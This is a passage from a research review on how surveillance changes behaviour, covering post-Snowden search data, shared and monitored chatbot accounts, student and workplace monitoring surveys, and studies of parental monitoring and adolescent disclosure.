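Economists found a smaller change on Google. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) examined 282 search terms in eleven countries, and they expanded the study to 41 countries for a 2017 book chapter. They had people rate how sensitive each term was, for instance whether searching for it might get someone into trouble with the US government. US searches for terms that might cause such trouble fell by about 5% after the leaks, according to *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*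 (Wittes, 2014). *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (Penney, 2018) reports that the 2017 chapter found a fall of 4%.

Most of these terms, unlike those on Penney's list, were not about terrorism, and the two studies measured different things, so a fall of 4% or 5% does not contradict his larger figure. It is closer to the small drop in comfort with searching that Festic and colleagues produced in their experiment. In the 2015 version of *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, people across the eleven countries, not just Americans, searched less for terms they believed might get them into trouble with the US government.

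The Google figures, unlike Wikipedia's, can fall even when people search for a term as often as before. They come from Google Trends, a public tool that gives each term's share of all searches, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. If people search for "dirty bomb" 1,000 times a day all year while searches on other subjects grow by 5%, the term's share falls by almost 5%. Marthews and Tucker compared sensitive terms with popular ones to allow for such changes, but the popular terms were not a true control group.

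StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) accepted that there had been "a small but definite change" in US searches. It called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration", and said that some other categories of search had fallen similarly. If so, the leaks may have contributed less to the fall than its timing suggests.

Some people may have made the same searches elsewhere. Traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose after the leaks. In *Chilling effects and the stock market response to the Snowden revelations*, Rosso, Nasir and Farhadloo (2020) used DuckDuckGo's data to study what they call the "Snowden effect", an abrupt change in search behaviour from June 2013, which they classify as a chilling effect. But someone who moves a search from Google to DuckDuckGo still makes it, so the rise in traffic is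 better evidence of displacement than of chilling.

DuckDuckGo was tiny compared with Google, but it could still have absorbed many of Google's sensitive searches, because they are also a tiny part of Google's traffic. The rise in DuckDuckGo's total traffic cannot show whether it did, since new users may have moved all their searches there, including those for recipes and train times. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people across both search engines, but many of those who switched were trying to avoid this kind of tracking.

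Other evidence suggests that people soon returned to their old habits. Penney describes a study in which Sören Preibusch examined searches on Microsoft's Bing and use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. Preibusch found a change immediately after the leaks, but it "faded quickly". His data covered different services from Penney's and ended seven months earlier, in January 2014, so Wikipedia readers may have reacted for longer.

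### Is there anything comparable for chatbots?

Two events in 2025 might have had a similar effect on ChatGPT users. In May, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output as possible evidence in a copyright case, even if users had deleted the conversation or used a temporary chat. The requirement to keep new chats ended in late September. In August, OpenAI said it might refer users to the police if they appeared to pose an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

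No published study appears to have measured whether users changed what they asked, deleted fewer chats or used temporary chats less after either event. There also appears to be no equivalent study of another company's chatbot. Complaints on social media show that some users disliked the order, but not how many of them changed their behaviour.

OpenAI could study the order with an interrupted time series. It would have a better comparison group than Penney had, because the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities. If sensitive questions had become less common on consumer accounts in June 2025 but not on Enterprise and Edu accounts, the order would be a more plausible cause than a change in the chatbot. The comparison would be imperfect, because people use work accounts for different things and may already expect their employer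 to be watching.

The timing would also make a change in use hard to explain. News of the order spread in early June, when many schools were closing for the summer and pupils had less reason to use a chatbot. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, in August, the same month as its statement about the police. Many users probably never heard of the order or the statement, so even a strong reaction among those who did could be hard to see in the total.

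Use of temporary chats could have risen or fallen when users learned that the company was keeping them. Some users might have seen no point in using them any longer, while others might have become more worried about privacy in general and used them more, if only to hide conversations from other people in the house. These reactions could cancel out in the daily figures, so researchers would need to follow individual accounts, with identifying details removed, to detect both.

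### What the user never typed

Even a complete log leaves out whatever the user decided not to type. If the 15-year-old mentions only her trouble sleeping, or borrows a classmate's phone, an analyst reading her log cannot tell whether she is hiding self-harm or has never hurt herself.

Penney could detect missing views because he could compare readership with the previous 17 months. This comparison works for a large group if the analyst can rule out other causes, but it does not identify the readers who stayed away. To detect a change in one person, researchers need a record from before that person knew about the monitoring.

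For *Observer Effect in Social Media Use* (2024), Saha, Gupta and colleagues studied more than 300 Facebook users who agreed to share their data. The data covered an average of 82 months before they joined the study and five months afterwards. The participants had written the earlier posts without knowing that researchers would read them. The team used each person's history to forecast how much they would normally have posted after joining, then compared the forecast with what they actually did.

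Participants with high cognitive ability and low neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and distress) posted less as soon as they enrolled, while those who scored high on openness to experience posted more. Most participants also used fewer first-person pronouns such as "I" and "me", which Saha and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were sharing less intimate material.

This is useful evidence of adjustment, because a simple count of posts would not show a change in someone who posts as often as before but writes less about herself. But Saha and colleagues did not randomly assign people to join, so behavior could differ from the forecast for other reasons, such as a new job or a loss of interest in Facebook. Facebook posts also already have an audience of friends, so a chatbot user who believes nobody else is reading has more privacy to lose and might react more strongly.

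### Who hands over a chat history

Researchers who want real chatbot conversations often ask people to donate old ones. Unlike newly recorded conversations, these were written before people knew about the study. Saha and colleagues' results suggest that asking people to install recording software and carry on as normal would change some of what they typed.

Donation creates a different problem, selection bias, because the people or conversations in the sample can differ systematically from those left out. The supplement to a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* reports that the 237 people who donated their chat histories differed from the participants who did not. Findings from those histories may therefore not hold for the study's other participants, let alone for chatbot users in general.

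The bias can be large if what people have written affects whether they donate their chat histories. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users have discussed self-harm with a chatbot. If 10% of them donate, and 30% of the other 900 do, researchers receive 280 histories, of which ten mention self-harm. They would estimate that 3.6% of users had discussed it, when the true figure is 10%.

Statistical weighting can correct for some differences between donors and other users. If too few young people donate, for example, researchers can give more weight to those who do. But this assumes that young donors have told the chatbot similar things to other young people. If the people with the most private conversations are the least willing to donate at every age, weighting by age won't remove that bias. Donors can also delete conversations before handing over the rest, and temporary chats may be missing from the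 history they download.

Public chat datasets can miss both the people who avoid monitoring and the things that monitored users choose not to write. For WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations, researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to let them collect and publish what they typed. Those who objected could go elsewhere, and those who stayed had reason to expect strangers to read their messages. The large number of conversations reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for either omission.

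Such a dataset could overstate sensitive use rather than understate it, because people may turn to a free public service to keep embarrassing requests off their own accounts. The dataset can still show that people ask a chatbot for a certain kind of help and how the chatbot answers, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many people ask.

Suppose 1% of the conversations in a public dataset mention self-harm, and a school uses that figure to predict how many alerts its new monitoring software will produce. If the software produces half as many, the pupils may be in less distress than the people in the dataset, or they may be hiding more because a teacher could see what they write. The school cannot tell which by comparing the two figures, because the people in the dataset were a different group and knew of a different audience.

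## What monitored users report: shared accounts, schools and workplaces

Users may be willing to tell a researcher what they kept out of their chats. The most relevant evidence is Song and colleagues' South Korean study of shared accounts. Its participants could usually read one another's conversations, much as a parent or manager can when a monitoring system gives them transcripts. Surveys of students and studies of monitored employees cover far more people, but most are about computer use in general, so they provide less evidence about what people keep from a chatbot.

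### People who share an account

Song and colleagues surveyed 245 people who shared accounts and interviewed 36, including 20 from the survey. Of those surveyed, 45% shared with family, 26% with friends, 23% with coworkers and 8% with strangers. Groups averaged about three members, but roughly one in five respondents did not know exactly how many people were on the account. The person monitoring in this study is therefore another user, who may be a parent or a boss but often has no authority over the person writing.

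One interviewee reported using more formal and polite language because co-users could see the exact wording. Another wanted to ask the chatbot to tell a fortune from a birthdate but didn't. Others said they deleted or edited their chats or used temporary ones, and some opened separate free accounts for a few private conversations.

Song and colleagues divide what people did by timing, calling it "censorship" if it came before writing and "concealment" if it came afterwards. Grouping the same behaviors by their effect on the overseer gives a different division. Polite wording is adjustment, since co-users could still tell what the person was asking. Someone who drops a question about fortune-telling and someone who asks it and then deletes the chat are both practicing concealment, because they hide the question from co-users equally well. Using a free account is displacement.

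One person may respond to monitoring in several ways. A team leader whose company shared a ChatGPT account deleted her chats so that colleagues would not form "unnecessary impressions" of her. She said some might decide that she did nothing but work, and others that she lacked basic knowledge. She mainly used her own free account for personal matters. When she practised English on the shared account, she sometimes polished her wording to make her English seem better. Anyone who read that account would have learned little about her worries and thought her English was better than it was.

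She was not the only one to write with readers in mind. An account owner admitted that "part of me actually wants others to see it", hoping to be a good influence. Another interviewee, after a fight with a girlfriend, asked the chatbot whether she was the one at fault. The girlfriend read the chat and disputed it. Song and colleagues treat this as an example of writing for an audience, though it is unclear from the interviewee's words whether the question was meant as a message to her.

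Some interviewees preferred to share an account with people they were less close to. One turned down a friend's suggestion that four of them share an account and instead joined a group of strangers through a commercial service, explaining, "With close friends, I became more self-conscious, almost shy." Strangers cannot tease someone at dinner or repeat a secret to mutual friends. Another interviewee was more comfortable sharing with a brother's acquaintance from work than with the brother.

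People who split the cost of an account, sometimes with strangers, worried more about leaking personal data such as a birthdate, while people who shared with friends or relatives were more cautious about everyday personal details. What users hide may therefore depend on who can read their chats. A teenager whose mother reads her chats is closer to the second group. Her mother already knows her name and birthday, so she may want to hide her thoughts and feelings instead.

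The preference for sharing with strangers comes from individual interviews, and the study does not establish how common it is. In the survey, 92% of respondents shared accounts with people they knew. That may reflect convenience or generosity more than comfort, since many owners let a relative or friend use an account they were already paying for.

### What the co-users read

Thirty of the 36 people Song and colleagues interviewed admitted to reading other users' chats, although many groups had a spoken or unspoken rule against it. Some were curious, some wanted to check whether anyone was using the account before logging in themselves, and some wanted to copy a co-user's way of phrasing requests. One felt like "a half-caretaker" for a much younger sibling and read the chats to see how the sibling was using the chatbot.

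People who read someone else's chats sometimes learned things that nobody had told them. One interviewee found out that a brother had gastroenteritis and was glad to know. A mother read what her son had written about his feelings after a scolding, and felt it might have been better not to have read it. She had learned something important about him, but he had not chosen to tell her, and she could not discuss it with him without admitting that she had read his chats.

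The people who wrote the chats often could not tell whether anyone had read them, because nothing showed that a conversation had been opened. This may encourage snooping. Song and colleagues cite an experiment by Birnholtz and colleagues (2012) in which visible monitoring made people more accountable and reduced unnecessary checking on a partner, while invisible monitoring led to more voyeuristic behaviour.

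Snooping could also make the snooper more guarded. One interviewee compared reading a co-user's record to looking in a mirror, because it reminded them that the co-user might be reading theirs. People can thus come to feel more monitored without any announcement or evidence that someone has looked, because they infer it from their own snooping.

Expectations also differed within the same household. In one married couple who shared an account, one spouse said they could look at each other's chats, while the other insisted on privacy even between spouses. Survey respondents' descriptions of their rules contained 91 statements, 57 of them about privacy. Some rules prohibited co-users from looking at each other's chats, but others made writers responsible for protecting their own privacy, such as the rule that anyone who asks a sensitive question should delete it.

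The interviews are good evidence that people respond in these ways when others can read their chats, but not of how often. Song and colleagues do not report how many interviewees softened their wording or opened a second account. They first recruited through their own contacts, social media and university communities, then partly through referrals from participants. This method, called snowball sampling, tends to find people who resemble one another. All the participants came from one country and described their own behaviour from memory.

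The study also had no comparison group of people with private accounts, so it can't show how many interviewees would have kept quiet even on a private account. One interviewee avoided telling the chatbot about personal worries because siblings or acquaintances shared the account, but added that it would probably have been the same on a private one. People who mind most about others reading their chats may also refuse to share an account, so the study could miss the strongest reactions.

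### Why people who worry still confide in chatbots

Many people use chatbots even though they consider the conversations sensitive. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly, and 82% rated conversations with chatbots as sensitive or highly sensitive. As a group, respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than text messages or phone calls. They also doubted that their chats would stay private, with an average agreement of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100.

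Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances, 27% their mental health and 21% personal relationships. If 82% considered chats sensitive and 47% discussed health, at least 29% of the sample did both, because the two figures add up to 129%.

These results can both be true. People may rate their chats as sensitive because they have discussed their health in them. The topic figures also cover everything from a question about a stiff neck to an account of a miscarriage. The survey did not ask what people had left out, so someone who discusses health with ChatGPT every week might never mention the illness that worries them most.

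In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen found similar reluctance among 267 American chatbot users. About 61% were uncomfortable or very uncomfortable sharing personal information with a chatbot, and 70% were hesitant to share medical information. But only 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. Gumusel and colleagues relate this to the "privacy paradox", in which people say they worry about privacy but do little to protect it, perhaps because they don't know how, find it too complicated or value convenience more.

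Chiu and Foote (2026) offer a more specific explanation, based on interviews with 15 adults who used AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. They distinguish horizontal privacy, which concerns the person or character one is talking to, from vertical privacy, which concerns the company behind the service. A human friend on a messaging app is separate from the company that runs the app, whereas the company behind an AI companion also runs the character. Many interviewees still trusted the character more than they trusted the company.

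A person may hold both attitudes at once. One interviewee who used Replika, a companion app, found it easy to confide in because the character wouldn't judge and there was "no risk at all" of its telling anyone. The same person would not upload a photo, because the company could trace a face to its owner but probably couldn't trace a piece of text. Four of the 15 interviewees used fake names, and one used a separate email address. Worry about the company affected how identifiable they were more than which subjects they raised.

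Other interviewees carried on for different reasons. One considered their own data too unimportant to worry about. Several worried less about the company collecting too much than about it losing their conversations, which were the basis of a relationship they valued. One said the companion made it easier to "overshare, especially by mistake". That fits the small experiment by Nezhad and colleagues, in which people paid little attention to personal details until a panel reminded them. People think about privacy less when talking to a sympathetic chatbot than when answering a survey about it.

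Some of these defences work only when the person monitoring does not know the user. A fake name may hide someone from Replika's staff, but it does not help a girl whose mother knows the account is hers. She can protect herself only by changing what she says, leaving things out, or saying them elsewhere. The number of people who discuss their health when a company could be reading is therefore a poor guide to how many would do so if a parent could be reading.

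One result from Tran and colleagues seems to contradict this. They gave each respondent 30 short scenarios about someone obtaining their ChatGPT conversations. Each scenario combined seven randomly chosen details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate the use was and how much it would concern them. Neither the recipient nor the purpose significantly affected either rating.

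Consent made a small difference compared with the general disapproval. When the scenario said that nobody had told the user about the data collection, people rated it about four points less appropriate and about two points more concerning than when the user was asked for consent in advance. Across all scenarios, the average ratings were 38 for appropriateness and 67 for concern.

However, every recipient was either an organisation, such as a hospital, insurance company or government agency, or a researcher the respondent did not know. None was a mother, teacher, manager or friend. People may see little difference between two institutions but still care a lot whether a stranger or a relative reads their chats, as some of Song and colleagues' interviewees did. Researchers could easily test this by adding relatives and employers to the same scenarios, although the answers would still be about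 imagined situations.

### Students on monitored devices

Schools may use software that records students' searches and emails or lets staff see their screens. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, surveyed 420 high-school students for *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021). Of these students, 60% said they did not share their true thoughts or ideas online because they knew about the monitoring, according to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021).

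Education Week (2022) reported that a year later, about half of students agreed with a similar statement, and about 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. The difference from the earlier 60% does not show that students had become used to monitoring. With 420 students in the first survey, chance alone could easily move its figure by five points in either direction, and the two surveys may have differed in other ways.

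The statement about true thoughts is also hard to interpret. It combines a behaviour with a reason for it, so a student who keeps quiet online mainly for fear of classmates can't answer it accurately. The survey was about monitoring, which may have made monitoring seem a more important reason than it usually is. "True thoughts" could mean a fear of going home or an insult about a teacher. The result is good evidence that many students believe monitoring restrains them, but it doesn't show how much less they write or what schools fail to learn because of it.

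"More careful" is similarly broad. One student may have given up searching for ways to cheat, which the school would welcome. Another may search for "why am I always tired" instead of "depression", which is adjusting or concealing depending on how much the new wording hides. A third may move the search by waiting until she gets home.

A comparison with students whose schools do not monitor them would help, but there are few such students. In 2025, 87% of the 1,030 high-school students in CDT's *Hand in Hand* said their school monitored online activity, while 6%, or about 60 students, said it did not. Even if those 60 were more candid online, something else about their schools might explain the difference.

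CDT's *Out of Step* (2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,316 high-school students, in which 49% were comfortable with monitoring, down from 63% in 2022. The 2024 figure was 35% among LGBTQ+ students and 55% among other students. Students have some reason to be wary. Of those whose schools used monitoring, 20% said it had led law enforcement to contact them or another student, and 12% said it had revealed that they or another student were LGBTQ+.

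These last two figures include students who only heard about an incident, so they don't measure how often students were harmed. If the software reveals one boy's sexuality and 50 schoolmates hear about it, all 51 can answer yes. But the story may affect what students type as much as the number of incidents does. A student who has heard it may avoid asking anything about sexuality on a school laptop, even if the school has since changed its software or rules.

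Students may also see monitoring mainly as a way to catch them breaking rules. In CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 70% of teachers said their school used it to find disciplinary violations, while fewer than half said it was used to find students in a mental health crisis. A student whose friend was suspended because of the software may not expect help if she writes that she has been cutting herself.

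CDT's definition of monitoring includes the contents of students' screens, so it can cover a chatbot conversation on a school laptop. But the questions about true thoughts and searches concerned online activity in general, so the answers do not show whether students are more or less guarded with a chatbot than with a search engine. Students might write more to a chatbot because it asks follow-up questions, or they might be more guarded because a full conversation could seem more incriminating than a few search terms.

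The difference could affect many students. CDT's *October U.S. Newsletter* (2025) reports that 42% of students said that they or a friend had used AI for companionship, mental health support or escape. Because this figure includes friends' use, the share of students who have done so themselves is probably lower. The figure also does not distinguish conversations on school systems from those on private phones.

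### Monitoring at work

Research on workplace monitoring is older and larger, but it mostly measures how employees feel and perform. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of many earlier studies. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, reported that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance.

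These results suggest that employers who can read their staff's prompts will meet less resentment if they explain what they look at and why. They do not show that staff will then write more candidly. An employee may think it fair for her manager to read the company chatbot's logs, but still never ask the chatbot about her pregnancy or her plans to leave, because her manager could see the questions.

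Performance is just as indirect a measure. Suppose logging prompts deters one accountant from wasting an hour a day on the company chatbot, while another stops asking it basic questions and makes more mistakes. Average performance might barely change, although both now use the chatbot differently. A second meta-analysis, by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), collected 233 results from 70 separate samples. It covered job satisfaction, stress, performance and counterproductive behaviour, none of which measures what employees leave out when they write.

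One possibility comes from the team leader in Song and colleagues' study, who worried that colleagues would see what she didn't know. Ignorance is rarely a secret at home, but at work it can affect a person's reputation and pay. If employees keep their simplest questions off a monitored chatbot, managers may overestimate their skills and cut training they need. Employees may also lose one of the chatbot's main benefits, the chance to ask something elementary without bothering a colleague.

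Employers can reinforce this without meaning to. Another company in the study, where staff activity was traceable across several systems, urged people to ask ChatGPT "specific and accurate questions". An employee there said the quality of prompts still varied widely, but someone with only a vague idea of a problem might hesitate to type it into a record that colleagues can see.

### Monitoring, blocking or a poor tool?

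People often leave a system for reasons unrelated to who can read it. In *Out of Step*, for example, 62% of students at schools that filtered or blocked websites said they had used workarounds. The survey asked about avoiding the filter, and 68% of the same group said the filter had blocked something they needed for an assignment. A student who gets around a filter to read about breast cancer for a biology essay may not care whether a teacher sees it.

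In that survey, 35% of teachers said their school blocked ChatGPT or similar tools for schoolwork. Students at those schools might well use chatbots on a personal phone even if the school monitored nothing, so counting them as avoiding monitoring would exaggerate the effect of monitoring.

The same problem arises with "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. An employee may use a personal ChatGPT account because her company offers no chatbot, bans the one she likes, or provides one that gives worse answers. She may also have used her own account for years and see no reason to change. A survey that counts unapproved accounts without asking why people use them cannot show how many people opened one to avoid being monitored.

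What people move may offer a clue. The table sets out what each cause would be expected to produce if it acted alone.

| Reason for leaving | What is likely to move | What might bring people back |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can read the conversations | Embarrassing or risky questions, while routine ones stay | A believable promise that nobody will read them |
| The school or employer blocks or bans the service | Anything people wanted to use that service for, including routine work | Permission to use it, even with monitoring |
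| The approved tool is missing or poor | Tasks that it cannot do or does badly | A better tool, even with monitoring |

The team leader fits the first row. Her company paid for a subscription she could use, but she preferred a free account for personal matters because, she said, she did not like leaving logs. The paid tool's quality is unlikely to be the reason, since free accounts usually have tighter limits. Hers is a rare detailed report of someone who used a work chatbot for some purposes and avoided it for others because of who could read the chats. It is only one case, and the readers were colleagues on a shared account rather than a manager inspecting prompts.

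Her choice also may not have hurt the company. An employer has little need to know about an employee's private life, and many would rather keep such conversations off a business account. Displacement matters more to the employer when the conversations are about work. If an engineer pastes a confidential design into a personal account so her manager won't see how much help she needs, the company loses its record of the question and its control over the design.

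Schools can also use monitoring to enforce bans. In *Out of Step*, 37% of teachers said their school used activity monitoring to check whether students had used generative AI to cheat. A student who writes his essay with ChatGPT on his own phone may be avoiding both the ban and the monitoring software. He would have less reason to fear the software if the school dropped the ban. If it dropped only the software, he might return to the school laptop and keep breaking the ban.

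An employer could separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose 30 of 100 employees use personal accounts for work, and the company then stops managers from reading prompts but keeps the same chatbot and rules. If 24 still use personal accounts three months later, monitoring may have been the deciding reason for about six. The true number could be higher, because some employees will not believe that managers have stopped reading prompts, and others will keep using their personal accounts out of habit. Comparing the result with a similar company that made no change would help show whether the six would have stopped using personal accounts anyway.

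Switching devices does not always avoid monitoring. In 2025, 29% of teachers at schools with monitoring told CDT that it extended to students' personal devices, and 39% said it continued outside school hours. A student might avoid a question on her school laptop, then ask it that evening on her own computer and write much more freely, without knowing that the school can see that too.

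## What parents learn by asking, by setting rules and by being told

Parents were trying to find out what their teenagers did out of sight long before they could see a list of chatbot topics. Psychologists have studied these efforts for decades, and for much of that time they advised parents to keep track of their children so that they would get into less trouble. In 2000, the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr argued that most of the research behind this advice had not measured how closely parents kept track.

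### How "monitoring" came to mean knowledge

In the 1980s, Gerald Patterson and his colleagues measured several things that parents actively did, using more than one informant. Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2006) recount in *Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior* that monitoring was the strongest predictor of police contacts and delinquency in that research. Many later researchers only asked adolescents how much their parents knew and called that "monitoring", so the parents of a talkative child could score high without asking anything.

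The idea that parents find things out by checking spread well beyond universities. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall recall television advertisements in which a parent said, "My kid doesn't smoke. How do I know? I ask!" Researchers were also slow to stop measuring parents' knowledge. More than a decade after Stattin and Kerr's article, Racz and McMahon (2011) still described earlier research as having largely measured what parents knew, not how they tracked their children.

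Adolescents whose parents know a lot about their lives tend to get into less trouble. If the parents learned what they know by checking, that is a reason to check more. But if their children volunteered it, the pattern may mean only that children with nothing to hide talk more freely, or that a warm home encourages both talking and good behaviour.

### Where parents' knowledge came from

Stattin and Kerr questioned 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They measured how much the parents knew separately from three ways they might have learned it. The examples below paraphrase questions from versions of the scales that later researchers used.

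| Measure | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Parental knowledge | Do your parents know what you do in your free time? |
| Solicitation | How often do your parents ask what happened in your free time? |
| Control | Do you need your parents' permission to go out on a weeknight? |
| Disclosure | Do you spontaneously tell your parents about your friends? |

Parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children told them. Disclosure was also the source most closely linked to delinquency. Adolescents who disclosed more broke fewer rules and had less contact with the police. Stattin and Kerr found the same pattern in both the children's and the parents' answers, among boys and girls, and among children with and without behaviour problems.

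Kerr and Stattin published a second study the same year, of 1,186 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. Again, parents' knowledge was more strongly and consistently related to disclosure than to asking or rules. Disclosure was also the better predictor of how well the adolescents were doing in general.

Soenens and colleagues surveyed 690 students in Belgium, with an average age of 17, and 566 of their mothers and 519 of their fathers. According to the students, how much their mothers knew correlated 0.62 with how much the students told them, but only 0.29 with the mothers' "behavioural control" (correlations run from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship). For fathers, the figures were 0.62 and 0.40.

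The gap between disclosure and behavioural control is much smaller in the parents' own answers. Mothers' knowledge correlated 0.46 with disclosure and 0.37 with control, and for fathers the correlations were 0.52 and 0.45. Perhaps teenagers give more weight to what they choose to tell, and parents to their own efforts. Mothers and their children also agreed only loosely about their relationship, and their ratings of the same aspect of it correlated 0.33 on average.

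The comparison with Sweden is also inexact. Soenens and colleagues' measure of behavioural control combined parents' efforts to find out about a child's friends and whereabouts with clear expectations about behaviour. They left out the questions about permission, which they considered a more domineering kind of control.

### Following families over time

Stattin and Kerr's first studies compared families at a single point in time, so they could not show whether asking leads to telling. Longitudinal studies, which question the same families repeatedly, can test this. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

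Later disclosure = a × earlier disclosure + b × earlier asking + c × earlier rules + error

Here a measures how much adolescents keep their earlier habits of talking to their parents. If b is above 0, adolescents whose parents asked more at the start later told them more than their earlier answers would have predicted. If c is above 0, the same is true of adolescents whose parents set more rules. Researchers can also make parents' later asking the outcome, to test whether adolescents' talking changes what parents do.

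Kerr, Stattin and Burk (2010), in *A Reinterpretation of Parental Monitoring in Longitudinal Perspective*, revisited the question with repeated surveys of Swedish families. Neither asking nor setting rules predicted an increase in disclosure, according to Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*. Adolescents whose parents knew more went on to break fewer rules, but parents' monitoring did not predict a fall in rule-breaking. These results answered the most obvious objection to the 2000 studies, that a single survey might have missed a benefit of asking that took time to appear.

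Kerr and Stattin also wanted to know how children affect their parents. Their project followed all the 10- to 18-year-olds in one municipality, and their parents, over five years. In their final report, published by the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, they wrote that when the project began, researchers in virtually every study in the field assumed that parents' behaviour affected their children's but not the reverse.

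### The dispute over the disclosure scale

The scale behind these findings is flawed because two of its five questions are about keeping secrets, and researchers reverse the answers so that hiding less counts as disclosing more. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall credit Frijns and colleagues (2010) with identifying the secrecy questions.

Suppose each answer scores from 0 to 3. One boy tells his parents nothing about his day but has no secrets, so he scores 0 on the three questions about telling and 3 on the two about secrecy. Another chats about school and his friends but hides his drinking, so he scores 2 on each of the first three questions and 0 on the other two. Both average 1.2 and so count as equally open, although only the second boy is hiding something his parents would urgently want to know.

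The secrecy questions may also exaggerate the link between disclosure and good behaviour. A boy who shoplifts has something to hide and will probably say so on a confidential form. His low disclosure score might then result from the shoplifting, so it would not show that talking to his parents more would have kept him out of trouble.

The scale also measures willingness poorly, because only one question, the one that includes the word "spontaneously", addresses it directly. On the other questions, a girl who talks about her evening because her father keeps asking could score as high as one who is eager to tell him.

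These faults matter less for the finding about where parents' knowledge comes from. Whether a boy tells his parents about a party or keeps it secret, he largely decides what they learn about it. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe later studies in the United States, Chile and the Philippines which also found that parents knew about the things their children revealed but not the things they concealed. In Chile, some adolescents told their parents almost everything even though nobody was actively monitoring them. The faults matter more for the advice that parents drew from the research. A measure that mixes telling, not hiding and answering under pressure cannot show which of these a parent should try to encourage, or how.

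### Whether good parenting produces disclosure

Some psychologists worried that Stattin and Kerr's results would lead people to conclude that parents hardly matter. Fletcher, Steinberg and Williams-Wheeler (2004) followed adolescents for a year, according to Kiesner, Dishion and Poulin (2009), and measured warmth, control and a form of monitoring much like solicitation. All three predicted how much parents knew, and adolescents whose parents knew more used fewer drugs and committed fewer offences. Fletcher and her colleagues argued that warm parents who also monitor their children create a home in which children talk. But they did not measure disclosure, so they could only assume that these parents knew more because their children talked to them.

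Soenens and colleagues looked at three aspects of parenting. Responsiveness is warmth and understanding, such as making a child feel better after a talk about their worries. Behavioural control is the combination of monitoring and clear expectations described above. Psychological control means manipulating a child's thoughts and feelings through guilt, shame or the withdrawal of affection, and has little to do with rules.

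Mothers' responsiveness, behavioural control and psychological control, as rated by the students, were each independently linked to how much students disclosed to them. Responsiveness had the strongest link. With the other two held constant, students who rated their mothers one standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) higher on responsiveness disclosed 0.44 standard deviations more. The same difference in behavioural control went with 0.12 standard deviations more disclosure, and in psychological control with 0.22 standard deviations less.

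Stattin and Kerr would not have objected to much of this, since they had suggested that parents influence what their children tell them. The more awkward result for them is that parents with more behavioural control knew more even when their children disclosed the same amount. For mothers, in the students' ratings, this direct link was 0.22, while the indirect link, in which behavioural control goes with more disclosure and disclosure with more knowledge, was only about 0.05 (0.12 × 0.45). Soenens and colleagues suggest that such parents also watch what their children do and talk to teachers, friends and each other.

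Judith Smetana, a psychologist who studies what adolescents tell their parents, advises parents to be responsive and keep talking so that children tell them things without pressure. This fits the Belgian results well. But according to Medical Xpress (2023), she also says that monitoring does not improve parents' knowledge and that everything depends on teenagers' willingness to share, which is a stronger claim than the evidence above supports. A mother who runs into her son's teacher, for example, may learn something that he did not intend to tell her.

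Soenens and colleagues surveyed each family only once, so they cannot show that warmth came first. They think influence probably runs both ways. It is harder to be warm to a son who shuts himself in his room and lies about his evenings, and his parents may resort to guilt because nothing else seems to work. The researchers also tested a model in which problem behaviour came before disclosure, and it fitted their data poorly. This slightly supports their account, but data collected at one time can fit several causal accounts.

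### When asking or rules might help

Asking might keep some adolescents out of trouble even if it doesn't make them talk more. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall report that in a study of early adolescents in the United States (Laird and colleagues, 2010), delinquent behaviour fell more when mothers asked more questions, but only among adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised or who doubted that their parents had a right to know what they did.

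Asking helped the doubters, which is surprising because they should be the most likely to resent it. One possible explanation is that questions deter offences. A boy who expects his mother to ask where he has been may leave his friends before they break into the school, and then tell her nothing. She would have prevented an offence without gaining any knowledge. Laird and colleagues' result is compatible with Stattin and Kerr's because the two concern different outcomes.

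Tilton-Weaver and colleagues (2013) studied Swedish adolescents and asked their friends directly about delinquency, because teenagers tend to assume that their friends behave as they do. Parents' questions made no difference to whether their children chose delinquent friends or were influenced by them. Parents' rules were associated with older adolescents choosing less delinquent friends, but with younger adolescents choosing more delinquent ones.

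Parents also change their rules as their children change. Keijsers and colleagues (2009) followed Dutch families from when the children were 13 until they were 16. As the children became more delinquent and disclosed less, parents relaxed their control rather than tightening it.

The Dutch result has at least three possible explanations. Relaxing the rules may have given the teenagers more opportunity to misbehave. Parents may have given up on rules that their children were already breaking. Or most families may relax the rules at the age when minor offences become more common, without either change causing the other. A single survey of these families could find that strict parents had better-behaved children, and a reader might wrongly conclude that stricter rules would have helped.

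### How much changes with age alone

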